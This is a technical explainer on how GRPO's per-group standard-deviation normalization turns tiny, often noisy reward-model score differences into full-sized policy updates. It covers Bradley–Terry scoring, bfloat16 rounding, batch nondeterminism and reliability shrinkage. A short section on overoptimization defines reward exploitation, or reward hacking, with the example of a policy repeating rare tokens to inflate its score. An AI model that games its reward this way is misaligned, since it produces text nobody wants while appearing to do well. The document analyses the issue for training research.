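# How per-prompt score normalization amplifies reward-model noise

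## How reward-model scores become policy updates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model towards answers that people prefer. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as summarizing, giving advice or replying in a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between pairs of responses and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a numerical score. Finally, the first model, called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

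For that last step many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt with one another.

### From comparisons to scores

The training data for a reward model are comparisons. A person, or another AI model, sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. Training has to turn many thousands of such choices into one number per response, and the usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

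P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of responses a and b, and P is the probability that a judge prefers a. When the scores are equal, P is 50%. It rises to 73% when r_a is 1 higher than r_b, 88% when it is 2 higher, and 99.3% when it is 5 higher.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the judges' choices. Each pair contributes a loss of −log P(chosen beats rejected). The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, so training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences.

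The formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would leave all the reward model's predictions unchanged. A score of 2.05 therefore isn't meaningful by itself, and neither is comparing it with a score of 1.30 on another prompt. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had to shift each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero before they could compare the models.

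The size of a difference does have a meaning. Rearranging the formula gives

r_a − r_b = log( P / (1 − P) )

The right-hand side is the log-odds of preference, the logarithm of the chance that a wins divided by the chance that it loses. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 0.05 means odds of about 1.05 to 1, which is nearly even.

This reading depends on how well the reward model fits the judges. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, write the formula with a noise scale, β, that divides the difference in true reward. When β is large, judges choose almost at random even between responses of clearly different quality. A reward model fitted without β learns scores that are already divided by it, so the same gap in quality yields a smaller gap in score if the judges were inconsistent. The labels can also lose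 information about near-even cases. Gao and colleagues always marked the better response as preferred, however slight its lead. The resulting scores were miscalibrated, and the team later rescaled them against labels that expressed degrees of confidence. Lambert reports that most developers likewise keep only which response won, even where judges also recorded by how much.

The model also makes stronger assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only differences in that number matter, and judgements of different pairs are independent. People often violate these assumptions, so the log-odds reading describes what a score difference would mean if the model held.

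### One GRPO step

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project that trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. One step runs as follows.

**Sampling and scoring.** The current policy generates a group of G responses to one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, while some later experiments on chat and summarization used 8. The reward model then scores each response. For example, a group of four might receive the scores 0, 1, 2 and 5.

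Subtracting the group mean of 2 from each score gives centred advantages of −2, −1, 0 and 3. An advantage's sign determines whether the update makes a response more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly. Here, the first two responses will become less likely and the fourth more likely.

The subtracted mean serves as a baseline. Without it, if all the scores were positive, the update would push up the probability of every response in the group, including the worst. Over many samples these shared increases cancel, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, but in a small sample they add a lot of random variation. Earlier methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimated the baseline with another large network, which took up memory and had to be trained alongside the policy, whereas GRPO uses the group mean.

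The subtraction also suits Bradley–Terry scores because it removes the per-prompt constant that the comparisons do not determine. *DeepSeekMath* similarly defends GRPO on the grounds that it compares answers to the same question, as do the comparisons from which reward models learn. That argument supports the subtraction but does not by itself support the next operation, which also removes the scale.

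The group standard deviation measures the spread of a group's scores. For 0, 1, 2 and 5, it is the square root of (4 + 1 + 0 + 9)/4, or about 1.87. Dividing the centred advantages by 1.87 gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. These z-scored advantages express each score's distance from the group mean in units of the group's standard deviation. The usual purpose is to control the size of updates when reward scales vary.

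**Weighting the gradient.** For each response, the training software computes the gradient of its log-probability. The gradient is a direction in the space of the policy's parameters, namely the direction that makes this response more likely. The software multiplies it by the advantage:

update ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(response | prompt)

where π is the probability that the policy assigns to the response. This is the policy gradient. A positive advantage moves the parameters along the gradient and a negative one moves them against it. Doubling the advantage doubles the push. The reward model sees only whole responses, so every token (a word or part of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, whichever part of the text earned the score.

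**Clipping.** Developers often take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and the policy drifts away from the version that wrote them. GRPO borrows a safeguard from PPO. For each token it computes the ratio ρ between the current probability and the probability at the time of sampling, and it maximizes

min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving updates once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. A token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still receives the full update.

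Clipping limits how far the policy can move on one batch, regardless of whether the advantages are reliable. At the first gradient step on a batch, the ratio of new to old policy probabilities is exactly 1, so nothing is clipped. *DeepSeekMath* used only one step per batch, so clipping had no effect on the updates in that run.

The last term, the **KL penalty**, discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The form common in RLHF becomes large when the policy favours text to which the reference model assigns very low probability. PPO-style training usually subtracts this penalty from the reward. GRPO makes it a separate term in the training objective, with a coefficient of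 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, so dividing by the standard deviation does not rescale it.

It is unclear how much protection the penalty gives. In experiments with PPO, Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping training early, though they cautioned that the result might depend on their settings. Most RLHF systems still include the penalty, but Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have turned it off.

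### Right-or-wrong rewards and continuous scores

GRPO became popular largely through tasks where a program can check the answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known solution and returns 1 or 0. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, instead scored responses with a learned reward model, whose training data came from rule-based judgements of correctness. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) oversimplifies this history when it states that GRPO was originally designed for rewards that a program can check.

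Both kinds of reward remain in use, sometimes within one project. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained some models on ordinary chat prompts with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and others on competition mathematics with a checker that returned 0 or 1.

The two kinds of reward spread scores differently within a group. A checker gives each response 0 or 1, so a group of eight cannot be almost tied. If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every centred advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. In any other group, the standard deviation is at least 0.33, its value when exactly one response is right or exactly one is wrong.

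A learned reward model returns a continuous score, so two different responses almost never receive exactly the same score, even if no reader could choose between them. Because the gap between scores can be arbitrarily small, a group's standard deviation can come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. A 0/1 checker can't produce such near-tied groups, so we can infer little about how GRPO handles them from evidence that it works well on mathematics with a checker.

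### Overoptimization and reward exploitation

A reward model imperfectly approximates the preferences of the people whose choices it was fitted to. Overoptimization occurs when the scores it gives the policy's outputs keep rising during training while their true quality stalls or falls.

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure the effect carefully. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Training the smaller models on more comparisons led to better gold scores and less of this decline.

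Aouad and colleagues have since quantified the role of the data in a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence from the starting policy or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement and risks making it worse. The number of comparisons therefore limits how far the policy can usefully move, and movement in response to errors in the scores uses up part of that distance.

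Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that raises the score through the reward model's errors. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because, by an accident of the reward model's training, they increase the score. No reader wants such text, but the update rule treats its high score like any other. Many authors use "reward exploitation" and "overoptimization" interchangeably, but overoptimization describes how two measurements change over a training run, while reward exploitation describes what the policy does. Developers may see overoptimization before they have identified the reward exploitation.

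### When the scores are nearly the same

Suppose group A has four responses with scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.05, and group B has four with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 5, as in the worked example. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the best response would beat the worst in 99.3% of comparisons in group B, but in only 51.2% in group A. Even that small lead in group A may be scoring error, the part of a score that does not reflect the quality people would judge.

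Centred advantages preserve this contrast. The top response receives 3 in group B and 0.03 in group A, so group A barely moves the policy. GRPO then divides each group's centred advantages by the group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues left this step out of their method because, in their words, it "amplifies the noise in dense rewards", meaning rewards on a continuous scale. The question is what happens to the update when a group's scores are nearly the same, and how much of that update comes from real differences in quality.

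## What dividing by the group standard deviation does to close scores

Group A's scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.05 have a mean of 2.02, so the centred advantages are −0.02, −0.01, 0 and 0.03. Their squares add up to 0.0014, so the group standard deviation is √(0.0014/4), or 0.0187. Group B's centred advantages are 100 times as large, and so is its standard deviation, at 1.87. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor of 100, so both groups end up with the same z-scored advantages.

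| Response | Score in A | Centred, A | Score in B | Centred, B | Z-scored, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.02 | 0 | −2 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 2.01 | −0.01 | 1 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.03 | 5 | 3 | 1.60 |

The advantages are equal in the two groups, even though the best response would beat the worst in 99.3% of comparisons in group B and only 51.2% in group A. It would beat the runner-up in 95.3% of comparisons in group B and 50.7% in group A. GRPO still multiplies the gradient of the top response in each group by 1.60.

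### What the z-score keeps and what it removes

The match between the groups is no accident of the numbers. Each score in group A equals 2 plus one hundredth of the corresponding score in group B, and the z-score ignores any change of that form. To prove it, replace every score r_i in a group with a·r_i + b, where a is positive, and follow the calculation through:

- The mean μ becomes aμ + b.
- Each centred score r_i − μ becomes a(r_i − μ), because b cancels.
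- The standard deviation σ, the square root of the average squared centred score, becomes aσ.
- The z-score becomes a(r_i − μ)/(aσ), which equals (r_i − μ)/σ, its old value.

Losing b does no harm, since preference comparisons never determined it, and losing a can be useful. *GIFT* (2025) applies the z-score to a reward that contains an adjustable multiplier and an added term that depends only on the prompt, and uses the same proof to show that both drop out. A trainer might likewise want to remove the overall scale of a reward model, which depends partly on how consistent the judges were, but one divisor shared by all prompts would be enough to remove it. A separate divisor for each group also removes the differences in scale between prompts, which under the Bradley–Terry model distinguish a near-even choice from an obvious one.

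The z-score keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between scores but discards the group's mean and standard deviation. In both groups, the top score leads the runner-up by three times the gap between any other two adjacent scores.

If the scores in a group of two differ by d, one lies d/2 above the mean and the other d/2 below it. The standard deviation is also d/2, so the advantages are +1 and −1 for any d above zero. Only the sign of the difference remains, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Pairing group A's best and worst responses would produce the same advantages as pairing group B's.

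### Why the advantages do not explode

Division by a number close to zero suggests enormous results, and "exploding advantages" would be a natural name for the problem. It would also be wrong, because the centred scores shrink together with the standard deviation. The squared z-scored advantages in a group add up to

Σ (r_i − μ)² / σ² = Gσ² / σ² = G

so their average square is exactly 1 in every group that isn't completely tied.

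A limit on each single advantage follows. Write z_i for the advantage of response i. The advantages add up to zero, so z_i equals minus the sum of the other G − 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of G − 1 numbers is at most G − 1 times the sum of their squares, and here that sum is G − z_i². Therefore

z_i² ≤ (G − 1)(G − z_i²), which simplifies to |z_i| ≤ √(G − 1)

The limit is 1.73 for a group of 4, 2.65 for a group of 8 and 7.94 for the 64 responses per question in *DeepSeekMath*. A response reaches it when all the others have identical scores. The 1.60 in the running example is close to the limit for four responses.

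Near-tied groups therefore receive advantages of ordinary size. As Li and colleagues write, the division magnifies very small differences to values of order one. Those differences may not deserve that much weight. A developer won't find these groups by looking for unusually large advantages, but can find them by checking each group's standard deviation before the division.

### The division as a weight on prompts

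All the centred scores in a group are divided by the same standard deviation, σ, so the division changes the length of the group's combined update but not its direction. Training with z-scored advantages is the same as training with centred advantages and weighting each prompt by 1/σ. Group A's weight is 53.5 and group B's is 0.535.

The effect on a batch depends on how common near-tied groups are. In a batch of 100 prompts, where 90 produce near-tied groups like A and 10 produce groups like B, the near-tied groups account for about 8% of the total absolute advantage when advantages are centred and 90% when they are z-scored. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales updates according to their recent size, can compensate for a factor that affects all prompts alike, but it can't restore the balance between prompts within a batch.

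The weight also changes the strength of the reward term relative to the KL penalty, which GRPO keeps outside the division. Relative to that penalty, the division makes the reward term 53 times as strong in group A and roughly half as strong in group B.

*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) trained a self-driving planner to choose trajectories using rules that scored safety, comfort, speed and progress. After the first stage of training, almost 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, and their scores differed mainly in secondary matters such as comfort. Groups in which some trajectories broke a safety rule were rare, and their scores had a much larger spread. Dividing by the group standard deviation gave both kinds of group advantages of similar size, so the many small differences in comfort outweighed the few large differences in safety. The team fixed this by dividing all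 centred scores by a single constant.

*Plan-R1* used no reward model, and the small differences in comfort were presumably real, so the 1/σ weight can misdirect training even when the scores contain no error. Scoring error makes this worse because the highest weights go to the groups where an error of a given size makes up the largest share of the spread. Li and colleagues treat each score as true quality plus noise, and attribute the problem to groups where the noise variance is large relative to the quality variance.

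### Why right-or-wrong rewards largely escape

If a checker returns 1 for k of G responses and 0 for the rest, the group standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

When responses are scored only as right or wrong, the standard deviation is highest, at 0.5, when half of them are correct. In a group of 8 with both right and wrong responses, it is at least 0.33. This minimum falls as groups grow, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 0.24 for 16 responses and 0.12 for 64. The prompt weight 1/σ can therefore vary only from 2 to 3 in a group of 8 and from 2 to 8 in a group of 64. With continuous scores, weights can differ by any factor, and those of groups A and B differ by a factor of 100.

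The 0/1 scale offers a further protection. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the GRPO update on one prompt, averaged over its responses, equals

σ × (mean gradient of the correct responses − mean gradient of the incorrect ones)

With 0/1 rewards, the update contains a factor of σ with the division and σ² without it. For a given contrast between correct and incorrect responses, a group of 8 with one success therefore produces an update about two-thirds the size of the update from an even split. Such rewards have a small standard deviation only when the split is lopsided, which also makes the update smaller. Continuous scores can have a small standard deviation without a lopsided split, because the same pattern of gaps can occur at any scale. Group A has group B's pattern at one hundredth of the scale,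 and its update has the same multipliers.

Dividing by the standard deviation also affects right-or-wrong rewards, though far less than it can affect near-tied continuous scores. In very large groups, centred advantages push up a prompt's success probability p, whereas z-scored advantages push up 2·arcsin(√p). That function is steepest when p is close to 0 or 1, so the division gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. Bay and Yearick calculated that for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, the share of the gradient from prompts at the extremes rose from 13.9% to 24.7%.

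Checkers also make mistakes. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker accepts one, that answer receives an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Scoring answers only 0 or 1 still keeps trivial differences in quality out of the scores, because the gap between the two values is fixed. Averaging several 0/1 votes weakens this protection, because a single vote can then create a small gap that the division enlarges. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for film recommendations.

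### Exact ties, broken ties and rounding

When every score in a group is equal, the centred scores and the standard deviation σ are all zero, so their quotient is undefined. Trainers set its value by convention. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes GRPO as multiplying the centred scores by 1/σ when σ is positive and by 0 when σ is zero.

If four responses all score exactly 5, their advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. If one score rises by any amount, however small, that response receives the maximum advantage of 1.73 and the other three receive −0.58. With advantages that are centred but not divided by the standard deviation, a response that leads by δ receives 0.75δ, which shrinks to zero as the lead disappears. Most implementations add a small constant to the denominator, but this softens the jump only for groups whose standard deviation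 is comparable with that constant.

The smallest possible lead depends on the number format used for the scores. Developers often run large networks in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for the fractional part, which gives 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Scores from 4 to 8 therefore come in steps of 4/128, or 0.03125. The step is half as large between 2 and 4 and twice as large between 8 and 16. At a score of 5, the smallest lead corresponds to a preference of 50.8% and still triggers a full update.

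These steps appear in the scores of published reward models. Skywork's sample code for its 8-billion-parameter reward model loads the model in bfloat16 and prints scores of 13.6875 and −9.1875 for two answers to an arithmetic question. Both scores are whole multiples of 0.0625, the bfloat16 step for magnitudes between 8 and 16.

Rounding can substantially change the normalized scores in a near-tied group. Suppose a reward model computes group A's scores exactly and rounds only the final numbers to bfloat16. Adding a constant to all four scores before rounding should not affect the normalized scores, but it moves the raw scores into a range where bfloat16 values are spaced differently.

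| Scores before rounding | Step | Scores after rounding | Z-scored advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.05 | 0.0156 | 2, 2.0156, 2.0156, 2.0469 | −1.15, −0.23, −0.23, 1.61 |
| 5.00, 5.01, 5.02, 5.05 | 0.0313 | 5, 5, 5.0313, 5.0625 | −0.90, −0.90, 0.30, 1.51 |
| 9.00, 9.01, 9.02, 9.05 | 0.0625 | 9, 9, 9, 9.0625 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 17.00, 17.01, 17.02, 17.05 | 0.1250 | 17, 17, 17, 17 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

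The third response has an advantage of zero before rounding. After rounding, its advantage is slightly negative, positive, clearly negative or zero, depending on the arbitrary offset of the scores. Group B's advantages stay the same because its scores are whole numbers that bfloat16 represents exactly at all four offsets.

This kind of rounding doesn't systematically favour high or low scores. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) derives a mean rounding error of zero for values spread evenly between the representable numbers. But within a single group of nearly tied scores, the errors can determine which responses the policy learns to prefer.

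### Numerical variation in reward-model scores

A network rounds intermediate results throughout its calculation. The order of additions matters because the computer rounds after each one. Software chooses that order partly based on the number and length of the texts it processes together, so the same text can receive a different score in a different batch.

The most direct evidence comes from Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, which investigates a tool that tests reward models against preference labels. On 985 pairs of responses, one well-performing reward model agreed with the labels 76.4% of the time when the tool scored one text at a time, 77.1% in batches of 5 and 77.6% in batches of 20. The net change from single texts to batches of 20 was 11 pairs. GRPO would cancel a shift shared by both responses to a prompt when it subtracts the mean,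 but some pairs changed order, so the shifts cannot all have been shared.

Interconnects found several causes of the score differences besides rounding, including software errors in shortening texts and handling batches, so its investigation doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. In the worst example, five identical copies of one text received scores between −1.98 and −2.74 because the software did not properly support batches for that type of network. Z-scoring would give the highest-scoring copy an advantage of 1.94, just below the maximum of 2 for a group of five. The updates would cancel for identical texts, since all five have the same gradient and their advantages add up to zero. But the same errors would change the policy if the five answers were equally good but worded differently.

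*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports a much smaller difference. Moving filler tokens from one side of the text to the other changed a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's average score by 0.0005, which the paper calls generally negligible. That is true for group B and even for group A, whose standard deviation is 35 times larger than the change. But individual scores can change by more than the average if they move in opposite directions, and dividing by the group standard deviation can make any fixed difference matter if the group's scores are close enough.

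Experiments on text classifiers, which like reward models read a whole text and return scores without generating anything, suggest that the number format matters a great deal. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) trained 180 classifiers and scored the same texts under different conditions. Changing only the batch shape altered no predicted labels in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16 it shifted predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points, and the labels that changed were concentrated where two classes had nearly tied.

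The largest shifts may not carry over to reward models. In the team's tests, moving single texts from 32-bit arithmetic to bfloat16 changed about 1% of labels for classifiers that compare how probable the text is under each class, but none for classifiers with an attached scoring layer, the design closest to a typical reward model.

A language model's outputs can vary with hardware and batch size. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), changing the batch size from 1 to 8 moved a 4-billion-parameter model's scores for answer options by a median of 0.25 and by as much as 1.75. The scores came in steps of 0.125, so the median change was two steps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the most likely next token varied with different hardware and batch settings. Across four models and five test sets,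 the variation was roughly 5 to 11 times larger in bfloat16 than in FP16, a 16-bit format with steps one-eighth the size for numbers in the same range.

None of these experiments compared a reward model's numerical variation with the spread of scores inside its groups, so they don't show how often rounding determines an update. The measured changes range from 0.0005 to more than 1, and group A's standard deviation of 0.0187 falls within that range. Developers can reduce the variation by running the reward model in 32-bit arithmetic or by keeping the batch shape fixed. Kasa and colleagues got bit-for-bit identical scores whenever they repeated a calculation under the same conditions.

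Repeatable scores can still be wrong. According to *Discretizing Reward Models*, many popular reward models give different scores to equally good responses. More precise arithmetic would not remove those differences, and dividing by the group standard deviation would still scale them up to full-sized advantages.

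## How much of a small score difference is error

Dividing by the group standard deviation gives groups A and B the same advantages. If the score differences in group A are real, the policy gets a disproportionately large update for minor improvements. If they are mostly scoring error, the update is just as large but has little to do with quality.

### Scores as true quality plus error

Suppose each score is a sum of three parts:

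score = prompt constant + true quality + error

True quality is quality as people would judge it, in the units of the score. Subtracting the group mean removes the prompt constant. Let V be the variance of true quality among the responses to one prompt, and t² the variance of the error among them. If the error is unrelated to quality, the scores have variance V + t². Li and colleagues use the same model in their argument against the division.

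Reliability is the share of the score variance that comes from true quality:

reliability = V / (V + t²)

The reliability, V/(V + t²), also determines how closely advantages follow quality. The covariance between score and true quality is V, because the error is uncorrelated with quality. Dividing V by the two standard deviations, √V and √(V + t²), gives a correlation equal to the square root of the reliability. Centring and z-scoring only shift and rescale the scores within a group, so they leave this correlation unchanged. The formula describes the typical case, since errors and quality can be correlated by chance in a single small group.

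Errors can also reverse the order of two responses. If their true qualities differ by d, the scores differ by d plus the difference between the two errors. For independent errors that follow a normal distribution, the difference between them has standard deviation t√2, so

P(wrong order) = Φ( −d / (t√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50% when d is zero and falls towards zero as d grows relative to t.

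If a group has a true spread of 0.1 and an error spread of 0.3, the variances are 0.01 and 0.09, so the reliability is 0.1 and the correlation between advantage and quality is 0.32. Error accounts for about 90% of the average squared advantage, and two responses with a true gap of 0.1 are ranked in the wrong order 41% of the time. If the error spread stays at 0.3 but the true spread is 1.87, the standard deviation of group B, reliability rises to 0.97 and a true gap of 1 is reversed less than 1% of the time. Z-scored advantages still have the same average size in both groups.

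An advantage with the wrong sign makes an above-average response less likely, or a below-average one more likely. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, derived how often the sign is right. What matters is a response's own error minus the mean error of its group. With G independent errors, the variance of that difference is t²(1 − 1/G), slightly below t² because the response's own error is part of the mean. For a response whose true quality lies one standard deviation (√V) from the group mean,

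P(right sign) = Φ( √(V/t²) / √(1 − 1/G) )

In a group of eight, this gives 64% at a reliability of 0.1, 86% at 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.9. Zheng and colleagues call the formula optimistic, because most responses lie closer to the mean, so their signs flip more often.

The effect of scoring error also depends on whether the same errors recur. Fresh noise is error drawn anew each time a response is scored, so it tends to average out. With centred advantages, it makes individual updates more erratic but leaves their average over many groups unchanged. Fixed error recurs for the same kind of text, so it pushes the policy in the same direction each time. *Discretizing Reward Models* uses a similar additive model and treats the error as random for convenience, but describes it as a function of the response that a policy can learn.

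### The best estimate of a true difference

If true quality and error both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of how far a response's quality lies from the group average is

reliability × centred score

"Best" here means having the smallest average squared error. The slope of the best straight-line prediction of one quantity from another is their covariance divided by the predictor's variance, and in this case the slope is V/(V + t²). For normal distributions, no curve predicts better. Statisticians call this kind of prediction shrinkage because it pulls estimates towards the average. In the group with reliability 0.1, a response that scores 0.3 above the mean is probably only about 0.03 better than average.

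A trainer doesn't know V. But the observed score variance, S², estimates V + t², so a trainer who knows t can estimate the reliability as

max( 0, 1 − t²/S² )

For this estimate, S² needs a denominator of G − 1, because dividing by G makes it too small on average. Taking the maximum prevents a negative estimate when the scores happen to vary less than expected from error alone.

The following table compares the advantages that three rules assign to a response one standard deviation above the group mean, assuming a large group and an error spread of 0.3.

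| Standard deviation of scores | Estimated reliability | Centred | Z-scored | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 2.0 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.96 |

When the spread of scores is much larger than the error, shrinkage gives almost the same advantages as centring. As the spread falls towards t, shrinkage reduces the advantages towards zero, while z-scoring keeps their standard deviation at 1, however unreliable the group's scores are. Centring is closer than z-scoring to the best estimate, although it still overstates differences in narrow groups.

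Shrinkage, like the division, rescales a group's whole update, so it cannot reduce the update's proportion of error. In the group with reliability 0.1, that proportion stays at 90%.

The main obstacle to using shrinkage is that t must be known quite precisely. Group A's variance is 0.00047 when calculated with G − 1. Raising t from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the group's estimated reliability from 0.79 to 0.14 and the top response's shrunk advantage from 0.024 to 0.004. Group B's estimated reliability is above 0.999 at both values of t.

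Small groups also give poor estimates of their own variance. When there are no true differences, the observed variance still exceeds t² in 39% of groups of four, and the rule wrongly gives those groups a reliability above zero. Under the same condition, the estimated reliability exceeds 0.5 in 11% of all groups of four and 5% of all groups of eight. A variance floor, which sets a lower limit on the divisor, avoids estimating reliability for each group. Averaging several reward models can reduce t itself.

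### Whether a small spread means mostly error

A small spread is a clear warning sign if t is the same for every group, as the table assumes, but that assumption fits badly with a group as tight as group A. Suppose t were 0.3 and the errors were independent. Even with no true differences, four scores would have a standard deviation of 0.0187 or less in only about 1 in 1,900 groups, and eight scores would in only about 1 in 25 million. A trainer who regularly sees such tight groups can conclude that the errors within them are much smaller than 0.3.

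Similar responses probably share much of their error. If a reward model overrates long answers, it overrates four answers of equal length by about the same amount, and subtracting the group mean removes the shared part. Let T² be the total error variance of each response, and c the correlation between the errors of any two responses in the group. What remains after the subtraction is

t² = T²(1 − c)

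With T = 0.3 and c = 0.996, t is only 0.019, about the spread of group A.

True quality also varies less when responses are more alike. If V and t² both fall to a hundredth of their former values, reliability stays the same, so Group A's spread is compatible with a reliability of 0.9 or 0.1. To infer that a small spread is mostly error, we also need to know that t stops shrinking while V continues to fall. In that case, reliability approaches zero as the spread of the scores approaches the lower limit of t.

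Numerical rounding sets one lower limit on the error in a score. Rounding to evenly spaced values adds an error with a standard deviation of roughly the step size divided by √12. For bfloat16 scores between 2 and 4, where group A's scores lie, this is about 0.0045. For scores between 8 and 16, it is about 0.018, almost as large as group A's whole spread.

*Discretizing Reward Models* represents true quality as a whole number, on the grounds that people can perceive only a limited number of distinct levels. If so, V is zero whenever all the responses in a group share a level, and reliability is then zero however small the errors are. Whole-number levels seem reasonable for factual questions with several correct answers, but less obviously so for essays or advice, where many small improvements may add up to one that readers notice.

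### Accuracy on close pairs

The misordering formula predicts that reward models make more mistakes when true quality differs little. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) tested this by changing the gaps between responses while keeping their order. It compared learning from the original true scores with learning from evenly spaced ranks, which make the smallest gap as large as possible. The evenly spaced ranks produced substantially higher accuracy, and the improvement was greatest among the 10% and 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The improvement shrank as training data grew, which suggests that more comparisons reduce t.

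Developers see the gap between scores rather than the true gap. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 186,000 examples of user feedback from real conversations. On the normal difficulty level of RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can tell better responses from worse ones, the two models chose correctly 77.0% and 78.4% of the time. Accuracy rose strongly with the gap between the two scores. The models' scores run from 1 to 4 and are not on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a score-gap threshold found for them would not carry over to most other reward models.

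An older experiment gives a rough size for t on the usual scale. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) scored the same pairs with ten reward models and found that the models agreed more with GPT-4's choices when the average gap was larger. In two examples, the average gaps were 5.86 and 9.16, and their standard deviations across the ten models were 0.75 and 0.99. Each gap contains two errors, one from each score, so if these are independent, t is about 0.5 in the first example and 0.7 in the second. This calculation misses any error that all ten models share. It may also overstate t for near-tied groups, because the two responses in each example were clearly different and their scores probably had less error in common.

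People are inconsistent about close pairs too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 choices between two chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small enough that chance could explain the difference, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use for testing their model.

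In that experiment, existing Skywork reward models picked the response that the participant had called much better only 58.8% of the time on average. The task was unusual, because half of the responses drew on the participant's personal history and the reward models had to judge whether that helped. Still, the result shows that reward models can make large errors even on pairs that people find easy to separate.

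Human judgements can do little to show whether the order within group A is correct. Even if the group's scores are accurate, a judge who compared the highest- and lowest-scoring responses twice would make the same choice both times in only 50.03% of cases. Distinguishing the predicted 51.2% preference from an even split would take roughly 6,000 comparisons of that pair. Researchers can estimate accuracy at such small gaps only by pooling many pairs.

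Estimates of this error would also need to use pairs of responses like those compared in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading when its responses differ substantially from those the policy writes during training. GRPO compares several samples from one policy, which may share more errors and differ less in quality than the paired responses in a benchmark.

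### Different scores for equally good answers

Questions with several correct answers offer a more direct test. If the answers are equally good, any difference between their scores is error. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a set of such questions and checks whether the lowest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one by more than the correct answers' scores differ from each other. This is meant to ensure that training rewards correctness more strongly than a preference for one correct answer over another.

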